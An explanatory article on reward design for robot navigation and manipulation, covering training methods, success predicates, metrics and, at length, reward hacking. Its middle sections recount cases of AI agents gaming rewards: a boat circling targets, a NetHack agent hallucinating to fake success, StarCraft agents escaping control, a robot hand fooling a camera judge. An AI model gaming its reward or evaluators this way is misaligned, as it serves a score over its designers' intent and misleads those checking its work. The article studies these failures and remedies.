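# Reward design for robot navigation and manipulation

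## How a robot learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Roboticists use this method for navigation (getting to a place) and manipulation (grasping, moving and opening things). Much of the training happens in simulation because it takes many attempts. In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained virtual robots in scanned buildings for 75 million steps each. A physical robot taking one step a second would need more than two years to take that many steps.

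Someone has to write the program that computes the reward. For navigation and manipulation, the program usually reads the state of the environment, such as how far the robot is from the goal, whether the gripper touches the object, how high the object has risen, and whether the robot has hit a wall. In a simulator these values are exact and don't depend on a judge's opinion. Even so, a robot can earn the reward without doing the job, or earn it every time without being reliable, for at least two reasons. An exact number may measure the wrong thing, and the robot has to act on far less information than the reward program had.

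### One robot and one mug

A wheeled robot with one arm starts in the living room and has to fetch a mug from the kitchen counter and set it down on the living-room table. The *state* is everything about the scene at one instant that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of the robot, the mug, the chairs and the doors. The robot receives only partial information about the state, in the form of an *observation*, which is a set of camera images, perhaps a depth image, and readings from its own joints. It then takes an *action*, such as turning ten degrees or closing the gripper. The *policy* is the trained function that turns observations into actions. During training, it usually assigns a probability to each possible action and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so attempts in the same kitchen can differ. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start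 until the robot finishes or runs out of steps.

The reward program outputs a number after each action, and the sum of those numbers over the episode is the *return*. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. Designers often shrink later rewards using a *discount factor* γ, set slightly below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 for delivering the mug counts as about 3.7 if it is 100 steps ahead and about 1.3 if it is 200 steps ahead. The faster delivery is therefore worth nearly three times as much as the slower one, even though the reward program has no term for speed.

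### From scores to a better policy

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. It runs the current policy, finds the actions that turned out better than expected, and raises their probability a little. The expectation comes from a second network, the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose the robot stands at the counter, the value function predicts 6 more points, and after closing the gripper the robot goes on to collect 9. Closing the gripper then has an *advantage* of +3 and becomes more probable in that situation. An action that falls short of the prediction becomes less probable. Too large a change can wreck the policy, so PPO limits each round. At the common setting of 0.2, there is no training benefit to raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, say from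 10% to 12%. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The method averaged 0.82 with the limit. Without any limit it averaged −0.39, mainly because it did far worse than a random policy on one task.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for language models that solve mathematics problems, where the value function is typically a network about as large as the model itself. In GRPO, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the robot tries to deliver the mug eight times from the same start, gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each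 reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two successful attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained a route-following agent with groups of eight but did not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so amplifies noise in groups whose attempts barely differ.

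If all eight attempts fail and score 0, each score equals the group's average, so the robot learns nothing from them. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) discards such groups, along with those in which every attempt succeeds. Early in training on a hard task, every attempt fails in nearly every group. This is a strong reason to replace a *sparse* reward, given only on success, with a *dense* one, given on most steps. GRPO also doesn't generally give better results than other methods. In the robot experiments of *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), it did worse than PPO in every version tried. Its appeal is that it saves memory, roughly half according to *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026).

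Large robot policies have usually learned to imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Many are vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot actions. A KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence penalty keeps the policy close to what it learned before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the new policy gives every action the same probability as the old one, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. Training maximises the reward-based objective minus a small weight times the divergence. Li and colleagues set the weight at 0.01. *ABot-N1* (2026), a navigation model that marks its next goal as a point in the camera image and on some tasks writes out its reasoning first, treats the penalty as "non-negotiable" because without it exploration soon produces text that no program can parse, every reward drops to zero and learning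 stops. Yet *Z-1* (2026) trained a manipulation model without any such penalty, and so did *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. The kind of output may explain the difference, since *Z-1* by default retrains only the part of the model that produces movements, and a clumsy movement can still be a valid output. The penalty depends only on how far the policy's probabilities change, so it discourages helpful changes as much as harmful ones.

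### The tasks

By 2018 researchers were using so many incompatible definitions of navigation that a working group met to sort them out. Its report, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), classifies tasks by their goal. In PointGoal the robot must reach given coordinates. In ObjectGoal it must find an object of a named kind, such as a refrigerator, which also requires some knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them. Savva and colleagues specified one PointGoal task in detail. Their virtual robot is a cylinder 20 cm wide with four actions (turn left or right by 10 degrees, move forward 25 cm, stop), and it can take up to 500 actions to reach the goal. It must issue the stop itself, a rule Anderson and colleagues had insisted on because a robot that wanders across the goal has not shown that it recognised the goal.

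Other robots follow a route described in words, such as "go past the sofa, turn left at the stairs, stop by the sink." Li and colleagues use a version in which the building is a network of fixed viewpoints and the agent jumps from one to the next, so it doesn't have to steer or avoid collisions. *ABot-N1* uses a single model to reach points, find objects, follow routes, find the entrance of a named shop and follow a person, with every goal given as a sentence.

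Manipulation tasks are mostly short skills such as picking up an object, placing it somewhere or opening a drawer. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) chains such skills to rearrange objects in a simulated home. The mug errand is also a chain of skills: drive, pick, drive and place, plus "open" if the mug is in a cupboard.

The definition of arrival varies from task to task. Savva and colleagues require the robot to stop within 0.2 m of the target point, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) requires it to stop within 1 m of the object's surface, and Li and colleagues accept 3 m. A robot that usually stops 2 m short would score well under the last rule and poorly under the other two.

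### What a simulator can read and a camera cannot

A simulator stores the position of every object because it needs them to compute the next time step and draw the camera images. It can therefore find the distance from gripper to mug by subtracting two stored positions, and its physics calculation already determines whether they are touching. Distances along the floor take a little more computing. Anderson and colleagues recommend using the *geodesic* distance, the length of the shortest path the robot can take, instead of the straight-line distance, because a robot may be 30 cm from its goal but have to drive ten metres to get around a wall.

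A physical robot has none of these numbers until a sensor measures them or a program estimates them. Roboticists call them *privileged information*, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a tutorial, lists contact forces, object positions and exact velocities as examples. Some privileged information cannot be measured by any sensor. In *Fiatlux* (2026), where a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, the simulator can distinguish a bulb held by the socket from one merely resting in the same position, but no sensor can. *RoboARC* (2026), a set of manipulation puzzles, offers each task in two forms. One gives the position, size and velocity of every object and allows unlimited resets. The other provides camera images, depth and the robot's joint readings, and allows a single attempt.

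The reward can legitimately use privileged numbers because it is needed only during training, and the finished robot runs on its observations alone. The value function in PPO can use the full state for the same reason. Some designers go further and train a teacher policy on privileged numbers, then train a student policy to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from sensor data. The student is the policy that has to pass the final test, as the tutorial points out.

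An exact reward does not make up for what a robot's sensors miss. Savva and colleagues trained several agents with the same reward, computed from exact geodesic distances, and varied only the sensors. In unfamiliar buildings from the Gibson collection of scans, the agent with no camera reached 62% of its goals, the agent with a colour camera 64% and the agent with a depth sensor 89%. All the agents had a perfect location sensor, which real robots lack indoors.

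### Task, reward and metric

In this field, "the goal" can mean three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, including any unwritten limits. The *training reward* is the number the policy learns to maximise. The *evaluation metric* is the score people use to judge the finished policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates all three with a cube. The intended task is to pick the cube up and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The training reward adds up points for reaching, lifting and holding. The metric is the share of test episodes with a successful hold.

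The reward and the metric can rate the same behaviour very differently. Savva and colleagues' training reward gives a robot 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for every metre it gets closer, and subtracts 0.01 per step. Their metric is SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues proposed. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot drove. If the goal is ten metres away, a robot that drives straight there in 60 steps gets a reward of 10 + 10 − 0.6 = 19.4 and an SPL of 1. If it takes a twenty-metre route in 120 steps instead, its reward falls by only 3%, to 18.8, but its SPL falls by half, to 0.5.

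Neither the reward nor the metric includes collisions. Savva and colleagues' simulator lets a robot slide along a wall it has hit, and they saw agents without cameras bump into obstacles and follow the walls. Anderson and colleagues list contacts with obstacles only as an optional extra measure. A building's owner would presumably want the robot to avoid collisions, so the reward and the metric both leave out part of the intended task here.

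Some designers include the evaluation metric in the training reward, as *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) does with SPL. This removes the mismatch over detours, but a high SPL is then no longer independent evidence that the training went well. A policy can also score well on a metric by behaving in ways nobody wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies for a simulated humanoid scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the two human raters found the movement unnatural in all nine. Two raters is a small panel, but a hand-written policy that hopped facing backwards scored about as well, so the problem is hard to attribute to the raters' taste.

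### A reward for the mug errand

A reward is *environment-grounded* when a program computes it from the simulator's state or from instruments on the robot. The alternative is to have a judge, such as a learned classifier, score the robot. *VE2VF* (2026) trains physical robots this way, using a classifier related to the visual reward models that score a robot from camera images. A reward is *structured* when it adds up separate terms for named parts of the task. A reward can be grounded without being structured, such as a single 1 or 0 read from the simulator. The reward in *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) is structured, with five named terms, but only partly grounded, because two of the terms grade the model's reasoning and the format of its output.

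A reward for the mug errand that is both could have four terms, added up at every step:

reward = (metres gained) + 2 × (first grasp) + 10 × (delivery) − 0.5 × (collision)

*Metres gained* is the drop in geodesic distance to the robot's current destination, which is the mug until the first grasp and the table from then on. *First grasp* is 1 on the one step when the gripper first lifts the mug clear of the counter. *Delivery* is 1 when the mug stands upright on the table and the gripper has let go, which also ends the episode. *Collision* is 1 on every step in which the robot touches a wall or a piece of furniture. If the mug is six metres from the start and the table six metres from the mug, the undiscounted totals come out like this:

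| What the robot does | Metres gained | First grasp | Delivery | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the mug cleanly | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Delivers it, scraping furniture for four steps | 12 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 22 |
| Carries it to the table and drops it on the floor | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Reaches the counter and never grasps the mug | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The two failures now score differently, so GRPO can still compare attempts within a group of eight failures. However, the designer chooses the weights, and with these weights an attempt that breaks the mug earns more than half the reward of a perfect delivery. The sum also has no term for the mug's contents. A robot that carries a full mug of coffee on its side and sets it upright at the table also totals 24. If tilting the mug lets the robot drive faster, discounting will give it a higher return than the careful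 robot. That would be reward hacking, which means earning more training reward in a way that serves the intended task less.

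## What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave failures like that of the tilted coffee mug a mathematical definition. They compare the training reward with a *true reward*, an imaginary number that scores every behaviour exactly as the designer would. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the training reward and J₂ its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there is any pair of policies, π and π′, for which

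J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the training reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no switch that raises the training reward can lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner (the true reward). Suppose the training reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot can only clean each room or leave it, this omission doesn't make the training reward hackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher training reward but a lower true reward than another. If the training reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (training 1, true 1) has a higher training reward but a lower true reward than cleaning the other two rooms (training 0, true 2).

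### Why almost every reward qualifies

The condition is far harder to meet for policies that choose their actions at random, as they usually do in training. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant, so that every policy gets the same value. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, and summaries often repeat it that way.)

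Suppose that in the mug errand, a clean delivery is truly worth 1, a delivery with spilled coffee 0.5, and a failed delivery 0. The training reward ranks these outcomes correctly but gives the spill 0.6 instead of 0.5.

| Policy | True value | Training value |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers cleanly 55% of the time, otherwise fails | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always delivers with a spill | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The policy that always spills scores higher under the training reward, but the designer prefers the other policy. Changing the weight from 0.6 to 0.51 or 0.49 doesn't fix this, because any value except exactly 0.5 gives the opposite ranking from the designer's at some percentage of clean deliveries. A real robot's reward has many such weights, and no designer sets them all exactly right.

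The theorem still holds when we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the highest training reward, however small the margin, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, where Skalse and colleagues showed that a non-trivial unhackable reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found a degenerate exception to this finite-set result.

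The theorem shows only that a bad switch exists somewhere among all possible policies, and training may never make it. With the weights in the table, a policy that maximises the training reward delivers cleanly every time. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". As evidence of how often hacking happens, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

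Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice. It uses a reference policy, such as one that imitates human demonstrations, and requires the training reward to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The training reward is then hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. If the reference policy delivers cleanly 70% of the time and otherwise fails, its true value is 0.7. The reward in the table is not hackable by this definition, since the policy that maximises it has a true value of 1. But if tilting the mug saves so much time that discounting makes a spilled delivery worth more training reward than a clean one, the policy that maximises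 the training reward always spills. Its true value is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's, so the reward is hackable.

Neither definition determines whether the owner would be better off without a robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theory should compare a policy with a *baseline value*, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. By the numbers above, a robot that always spills is still worth having if a failed errand just leaves the mug on the counter, but not if the spill ruins a carpet.

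### Telling hacking from other outcomes

A robot that does the wrong thing may be hacking its reward, or it may simply not have learned. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking raises the training reward but not the real task metric, while learning that is unstable or never gets going is more likely due to a bug, such as a wrong field in the observation. To tell the difference, engineers have to log the task metric separately from the reward. They also have to keep logging it throughout training, because the two can diverge late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the training reward and the true reward rose together for a while, until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the training reward kept rising.

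A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts the standard example, a video-game agent that earned a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. A hacking agent would still have received the reward, but here the reward formula had no loophole, and the agent lost the reward when it missed the coin.

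Ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal because it maximises average reward. If the mug is on the counter in 999 of 1,000 kitchens, a policy that has learned "go to the counter" instead of "find the mug" misses only a thousandth of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with a nearly maximal average can have this fault. It recommends minimising the largest *regret* instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. In the one kitchen where the mug is elsewhere, the counter-seeking policy has the largest possible regret. In experiments on small grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels produced the fault. Existing regret-based methods were less prone to it, but they didn't always find a policy that minimises the largest regret.

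Strange behaviour can be a good way to do the task. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked so wrong that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and winning was its only goal. Whether a behaviour counts as hacking therefore depends on whether the designer would accept it after seeing it, not on how strange it looks.

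Whether a reward is hackable can depend on what its designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that researchers trained to find many different gaits, including gaits that hardly use the feet. The researchers had removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. This was a valuable result for researchers collecting unusual gaits, but it would have been a failure for anyone who wanted a robot that walks.

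### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Dharna and colleagues sort the cases of reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward formula is flawed and encourages the wrong behavior. In the second, the environment is flawed, and a bug or missing constraint lets the agent reach a sensible goal without doing the task.

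A flawed reward and a flawed environment each led to reward hacking in one test-bed, a set of small battles in the game StarCraft II. The flawed reward was for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents let wounded enemies recover and shot them again instead of finishing them off. In experiments without this extra reward, the remaining reward was reasonable, but the environment had a loophole. The agents left the area in which the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought well enough to earn the reward.

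Some hacks can be fixed by changing either the reward or the environment, which makes it hard to say which of the two was flawed. The StarCraft designers changed the rules at the edge of the map, so Dharna and colleagues file the case under flawed environments. They say a penalty for letting the game's AI take over would have put the same behaviour under flawed rewards. In a hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to keep running away across an endless plain, holding a piece of wall behind them as a screen. The researchers added both boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area, and Dharna and colleagues concede that the case could sit in either group. They call the boundary between the groups "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment together define the task.

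*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two versions of an environment with the same reward *exploitable* if some policy beats another in one version and loses to it in the other. Every such pair can be rewritten as a hackable pair of rewards in a single environment, so any flaw in the environment can be described as a flaw in the reward. Some flaws in the reward, however, can't be described as flaws in the environment. For example, if one function gives reward only for pressing a left button and another only for pressing a right button, whatever the state, no change to the environment reverses the robot's preference.

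The distinction is still useful to robot builders because a trick that depends on a simulator bug usually stops working on a physical robot, where someone will notice, while one that depends on a bad reward formula can work just as well in a real kitchen.

### Flaws planted on purpose

Stories like these are published because somebody noticed the behaviour, so they can't show how often hacking happens or whether a remedy works. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added known reward flaws to three standard simulated robots and measured true performance without the bonus from those flaws.

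| Robot | Ordinary reward | Planted bonus | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | Closeness to a target, minus effort | +50, once, when the tip stays in a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row | Holding down a button that tampers with the reward |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | Forward speed and healthy posture, minus effort and contact forces | 10 times the contact force, when force and speed are both high | A motion sensor overloaded by hard footfalls |
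| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Forward speed, minus effort | 1 point per millimetre of the front tip's depth below zero, when the tip is low and the speed high | A speed sensor too close to the ground |

In Reacher, an episode lasts 50 steps, and Opryshko and colleagues plot the true returns on a scale from −30 to −5, so a single +50 bonus outweighs everything else the arm can do. Random movement rarely triggers the bonus. The learning algorithm, TD3, which stores past steps and learns from them how much return each action leads to, found it through the intended task. Occasionally the target lay inside the bonus region, and the arm earned the 50 points by reaching the target and staying there. On all three robots, over ten runs each, TD3 learned to collect the bonus at the expense of the intended movement.

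The remedy, modification-considering value learning, screens each new experience before the robot learns from it. It first fits a *reward model*, a network that predicts the reward of a step, to steps collected by random movement, which almost never contain the bonus. Later, whenever an actual reward differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the program trains two copies of the learner for 10,000 updates each, one with the surprising step and one without it. It then runs the two policies in the simulator and scores them with the current reward model and value function. The program adds the step to the store only if including it did not lower the score. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

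In Reacher, the copy of the policy that learns from the +50 bonus moves the arm to the region and keeps it there. The reward model doesn't include the bonus and scores the arm by its distance from the target. That score is usually poor, so the program rejects the step. Comparing the policies after a single update fails because one update barely changes the behaviour.

With the screening, all three robots performed about as well as robots trained on the true reward, and so did agents in four small grid worlds with other planted flaws. Training took 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah.

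The robots may not have needed the elaborate comparison. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after the random phase and training on its predictions without screening. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robots. In one Ant run, however, the policy's true performance collapsed because it exploited the frozen model's errors. The researchers also tested a penalty for straying from a safe policy, which is related to the KL penalty. In the grid worlds, often no penalty weight favoured the intended policy over both the safe policy and the hacking one.

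Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the method. It protects the reward seen in the early data, so if that reward is wrong, the reward model learns the mistake. Their example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets as they reappeared and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The screening would not catch this, because points for targets are part of the ordinary reward. It would miss the coffee-spilling robot for the same reason.

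### Four premises behind trust in the environment

Computing rewards from the environment's state is a reasonable response to all this. A judge who watches a video can be fooled, as people were when a robot hand placed itself between the camera and an object and seemed to be holding it. A contact reading from the simulator would have shown that it held nothing. Spelled out, the argument for trusting such rewards needs four premises:

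1. The program reads the state correctly.
2. The formula captures what the designer intends.
3. No cheaper route earns the same reward.
4. The training world matches the real one.

If all four premises hold, a policy that earns a high reward in training also performs the task in the real world. Direct use of the environment's state supports only the first premise, so the other three need separate evidence.

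**Reading the state.** This premise is strongest in a simulator, but even there an exact program can read the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon game NetHack. The success test checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. One agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate, which makes every monster change its appearance each turn. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The agent reached a success rate of 40%, unheard of on that task, and the researchers discovered why only when they examined its behavior. The premise is weaker on a physical robot, because sensors can fail in the ways that the Ant and HalfCheetah bonuses imitate.

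**Capturing the intention.** Taken literally, capturing the intention means that the reward formula ranks every policy as the designer would. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that this allows very little error. In practice, it is enough for the behaviour with the highest reward to be acceptable. Even this can fail with perfect measurements. When a block-stacking reward measured the height of a block's bottom face, the robot learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

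**No easier route.** Since no formula is perfect, whether a reward is hackable depends mostly on whether training will find an easier way to earn it than doing the task, which the designer has to guess. The guess becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Earlier algorithms had played the same NetHack task without discovering the mould, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored better. A reward that has worked with a weak learner may therefore be hacked by a stronger one. Physical hardware can also provide easier routes. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to configure a circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The best circuit earned a near-perfect score by working as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

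**Matching the real world.** Policies can exploit errors in a simulator, whether its physics is programmed or learned. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, but it does not work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the set of possible policies is large, it is essentially unavoidable that the simulator will rank some policy above another when the real world ranks them the other way round. The only exceptions are when the two rank all policies alike or when one of them scores all policies equally. If the designer tolerates small reversals, larger ones can be ruled out by keeping the planning horizon short enough, and a less accurate model requires a shorter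 horizon.

Even if all four premises hold, a robot with a high average reward can still fail every time in some homes. Suppose one robot fails on a random 5% of its deliveries in every home, while another makes every delivery in 19 homes out of 20 and none in the twentieth. With a reward of 1 per successful delivery, both average 0.95.

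## Deciding when a task has succeeded

The simplest environment-grounded reward for the mug errand is 1 if the robot delivers the mug and 0 otherwise. Computing it requires a *success predicate*, a programmed true-or-false test of the state. On a physical robot, a person or a model watching video may have to judge success instead. Researchers usually evaluate the trained policy with the same predicate, so an error in it distorts both training and the published success rate.

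### Arriving at a place

Researchers have used several success criteria for PointGoal navigation alone. Savva and colleagues set a limit of 0.2 m along the shortest path to the goal, which equals the width of their robot. Anderson and colleagues recommend a default of twice the robot's width, which would be 0.4 m for that robot. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, used 0.36 m, twice the radius of their robot.

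The usual test for robots that follow a route described in words comes from *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), which counts an attempt as a success if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal. This limit allows an error of about one viewpoint in the network of viewpoints that the agent moves through. It is also well below 5 m, the shortest distance between any start and its goal, so an agent can't succeed by standing still. The test ignores the route because many instructions don't specify one, so an agent told to go past the sofa and stop by the sink can succeed without passing the sofa.

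A success rate also ignores detours, which SPL (success weighted by path length) penalises. Over N test episodes, the full formula is

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. Suppose the target is 8 m away and the robot drives 10 m and stops 0.3 m from it. With the 0.36 m limit the episode is a success and scores 8/10 = 0.8. With the 0.2 m limit it scores 0. The maximum in the formula is there for robots that stop slightly short. One that drives 7.9 m of an 8 m path scores 1 instead of 1.01.

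Partsey and colleagues also report SoftSPL, which replaces Sᵢ with the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that the robot has closed. The same episode then scores (1 − 0.3/8) × 0.8 = 0.77 regardless of the limit.

An average SPL is hard to interpret without the success rate. Anderson and colleagues point out that a robot scores 0.5 if it takes perfect paths but fails half the time, and also if it always arrives but drives twice as far as necessary. Most owners would much prefer the second robot. A perfect score may also be impossible. When Partsey and colleagues simulated motors that don't move the robot exactly as commanded, even a planner with a complete map reached an SPL of only 0.84.

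### Finishing a manipulation task

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, checks success with the predicates In, On, Open, Close, TurnOn and TurnOff, as listed in *Beyond Success* (2025). The task "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" succeeds when In holds for the bowl and Close holds for the drawer. ManiSkill, a simulator, uses numerical tolerances. The examples below come from its source code for PickCube and PushCube, its documentation, and the Hao Su Lab's page on an earlier version.

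| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| PickCube | The cube is within 2.5 cm of a goal point and the robot is almost still |
| PushCube | The cube is within 10 cm of the target's centre and still on the table |
| LiftPegUpright | The peg is within 0.08 radians (4.6 degrees) of upright and within 5 mm of the right height |
| StackCube | The red cube rests stably on the green one and the gripper has let go |

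The second condition usually rules out a false success. Without the stillness test, a robot could pass PickCube by swinging the cube through the goal point. Without the release test, it could pass StackCube by holding one cube on top of the other. In one *RobotWorld* (2026) task, the robot has to put a white mug on a table, and the predicate checks the mug's position, whether it touches the table, and whether the gripper has let go. Checking position alone would not be enough, because a mug can be in the right region without resting on anything.

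The timing of the test matters too. LIBERO tests the state after every control step and ends the episode as a success the first time the predicate is true, as *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes. Anderson and colleagues insisted that a robot recognise when it has finished a navigation task, but LIBERO's test doesn't require this. It also misses anything that would have gone wrong a moment later. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) is stricter and counts only the goals that are true when the episode ends. If a robot puts the butter in place and then knocks it away while reaching for something else, the butter doesn't count.

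### When the predicate is wrong

A predicate can count a failed attempt as a success (a false positive) or a successful attempt as a failure (a false negative). Suppose a robot is told to take the left of two pots, but the predicate mistakenly checks the pot on the right. An evaluation that uses this predicate will make both errors, because it fails a robot that takes the left pot and passes one that takes the right pot. If the predicate is used as a training reward, the robot will learn to take the wrong pot.

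False positives can also occur when a benchmark's predicates can't express part of what success requires. LIBERO's predicates describe a final state, so a robot that drops an object into place can pass. *Beyond Success* adds tests of whether the gripper holds the object until the intended release and whether the surface supports the object stably.

A predicate can also judge every episode correctly and still mislead people about the policy. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. It replayed the same starting scene several times, naming a different target object each time. Ten policies followed every instruction in 3.9% of 1,000 scenes. A program that chose without reading the instruction would have succeeded in 16%, and an agent built on the language model GPT-6 succeeded in 88%.

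The cause seems to be that each of the RoboTwin block tasks behind these scenes has a single fixed goal, so its instructions never have to distinguish one object from another. A policy can succeed every time by handling the same object it handled in training. A success-only reward on those tasks wouldn't correct this, because ignoring the instruction doesn't lower the reward. Still, two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so the training tasks don't fully determine whether a policy follows instructions.

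### Why success-only rewards are harder to hack

With the four-term reward for the mug errand, a robot that dropped the mug beside the table earned 14 points, compared with 24 for a clean delivery. A success-only reward gives that robot nothing. It has no weights to set wrongly, and it counts at most one success per episode, so a robot can't earn more by repeating a rewarded step the way the CoastRunners boat did. The main remaining way to hack it is to find a false positive, as the hallucinating NetHack agent did.

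In *GridToPix*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) say that checking whether a robot has reached a goal is generally easier than computing the remaining distance. In one of their tasks, two simulated robots carry a piece of furniture through a home. Each location of the furniture has more than 400,000 states, so computing the true shortest path is impractical. The usual reward for progress therefore uses the Manhattan distance (the distance along one axis of the floor plus the distance along the other), which ignores obstacles. A reward given only for success avoids the resulting error.

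A success-only reward does not penalize side effects that the success predicate doesn't check. If the predicate checks only that the mug is upright on the table, a delivery that spills coffee earns the same reward of 1 as a clean one.

### Why they starve learning

A robot rewarded only for success learns nothing until it succeeds by accident. In PointGoal navigation, a target 8 m away takes at least 32 forward moves of 25 cm. An untrained policy that chooses uniformly among its four actions will avoid the stop action for 32 steps in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. It must also drive the right way and stop in the right place. Requiring the robot to issue the stop itself therefore makes the first success much rarer, although it also makes the success predicate more meaningful.

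Jain and colleagues tested the effect of removing the reward for progress from three tasks. In PointGoal, the original reward was the same as Savva and colleagues'. The success-only version gave a reward of 10 × (1 − 0.9 × t/T) for success at step t, where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and zero otherwise. If T is 500, success at step 100 gives a reward of 8.2.

| Task | With progress reward | Success only | Success only, with GridToPix |
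|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal navigation (SPL × 100) | 55 | 0 | 64 |
| Furniture moving (success rate) | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| Simulated football, three against one and a goalkeeper (game score) | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Jain and colleagues trained PointGoal agents for 50 million steps, but the agents learned to issue the stop action immediately. None of the 15 configurations the researchers tried produced a useful policy.

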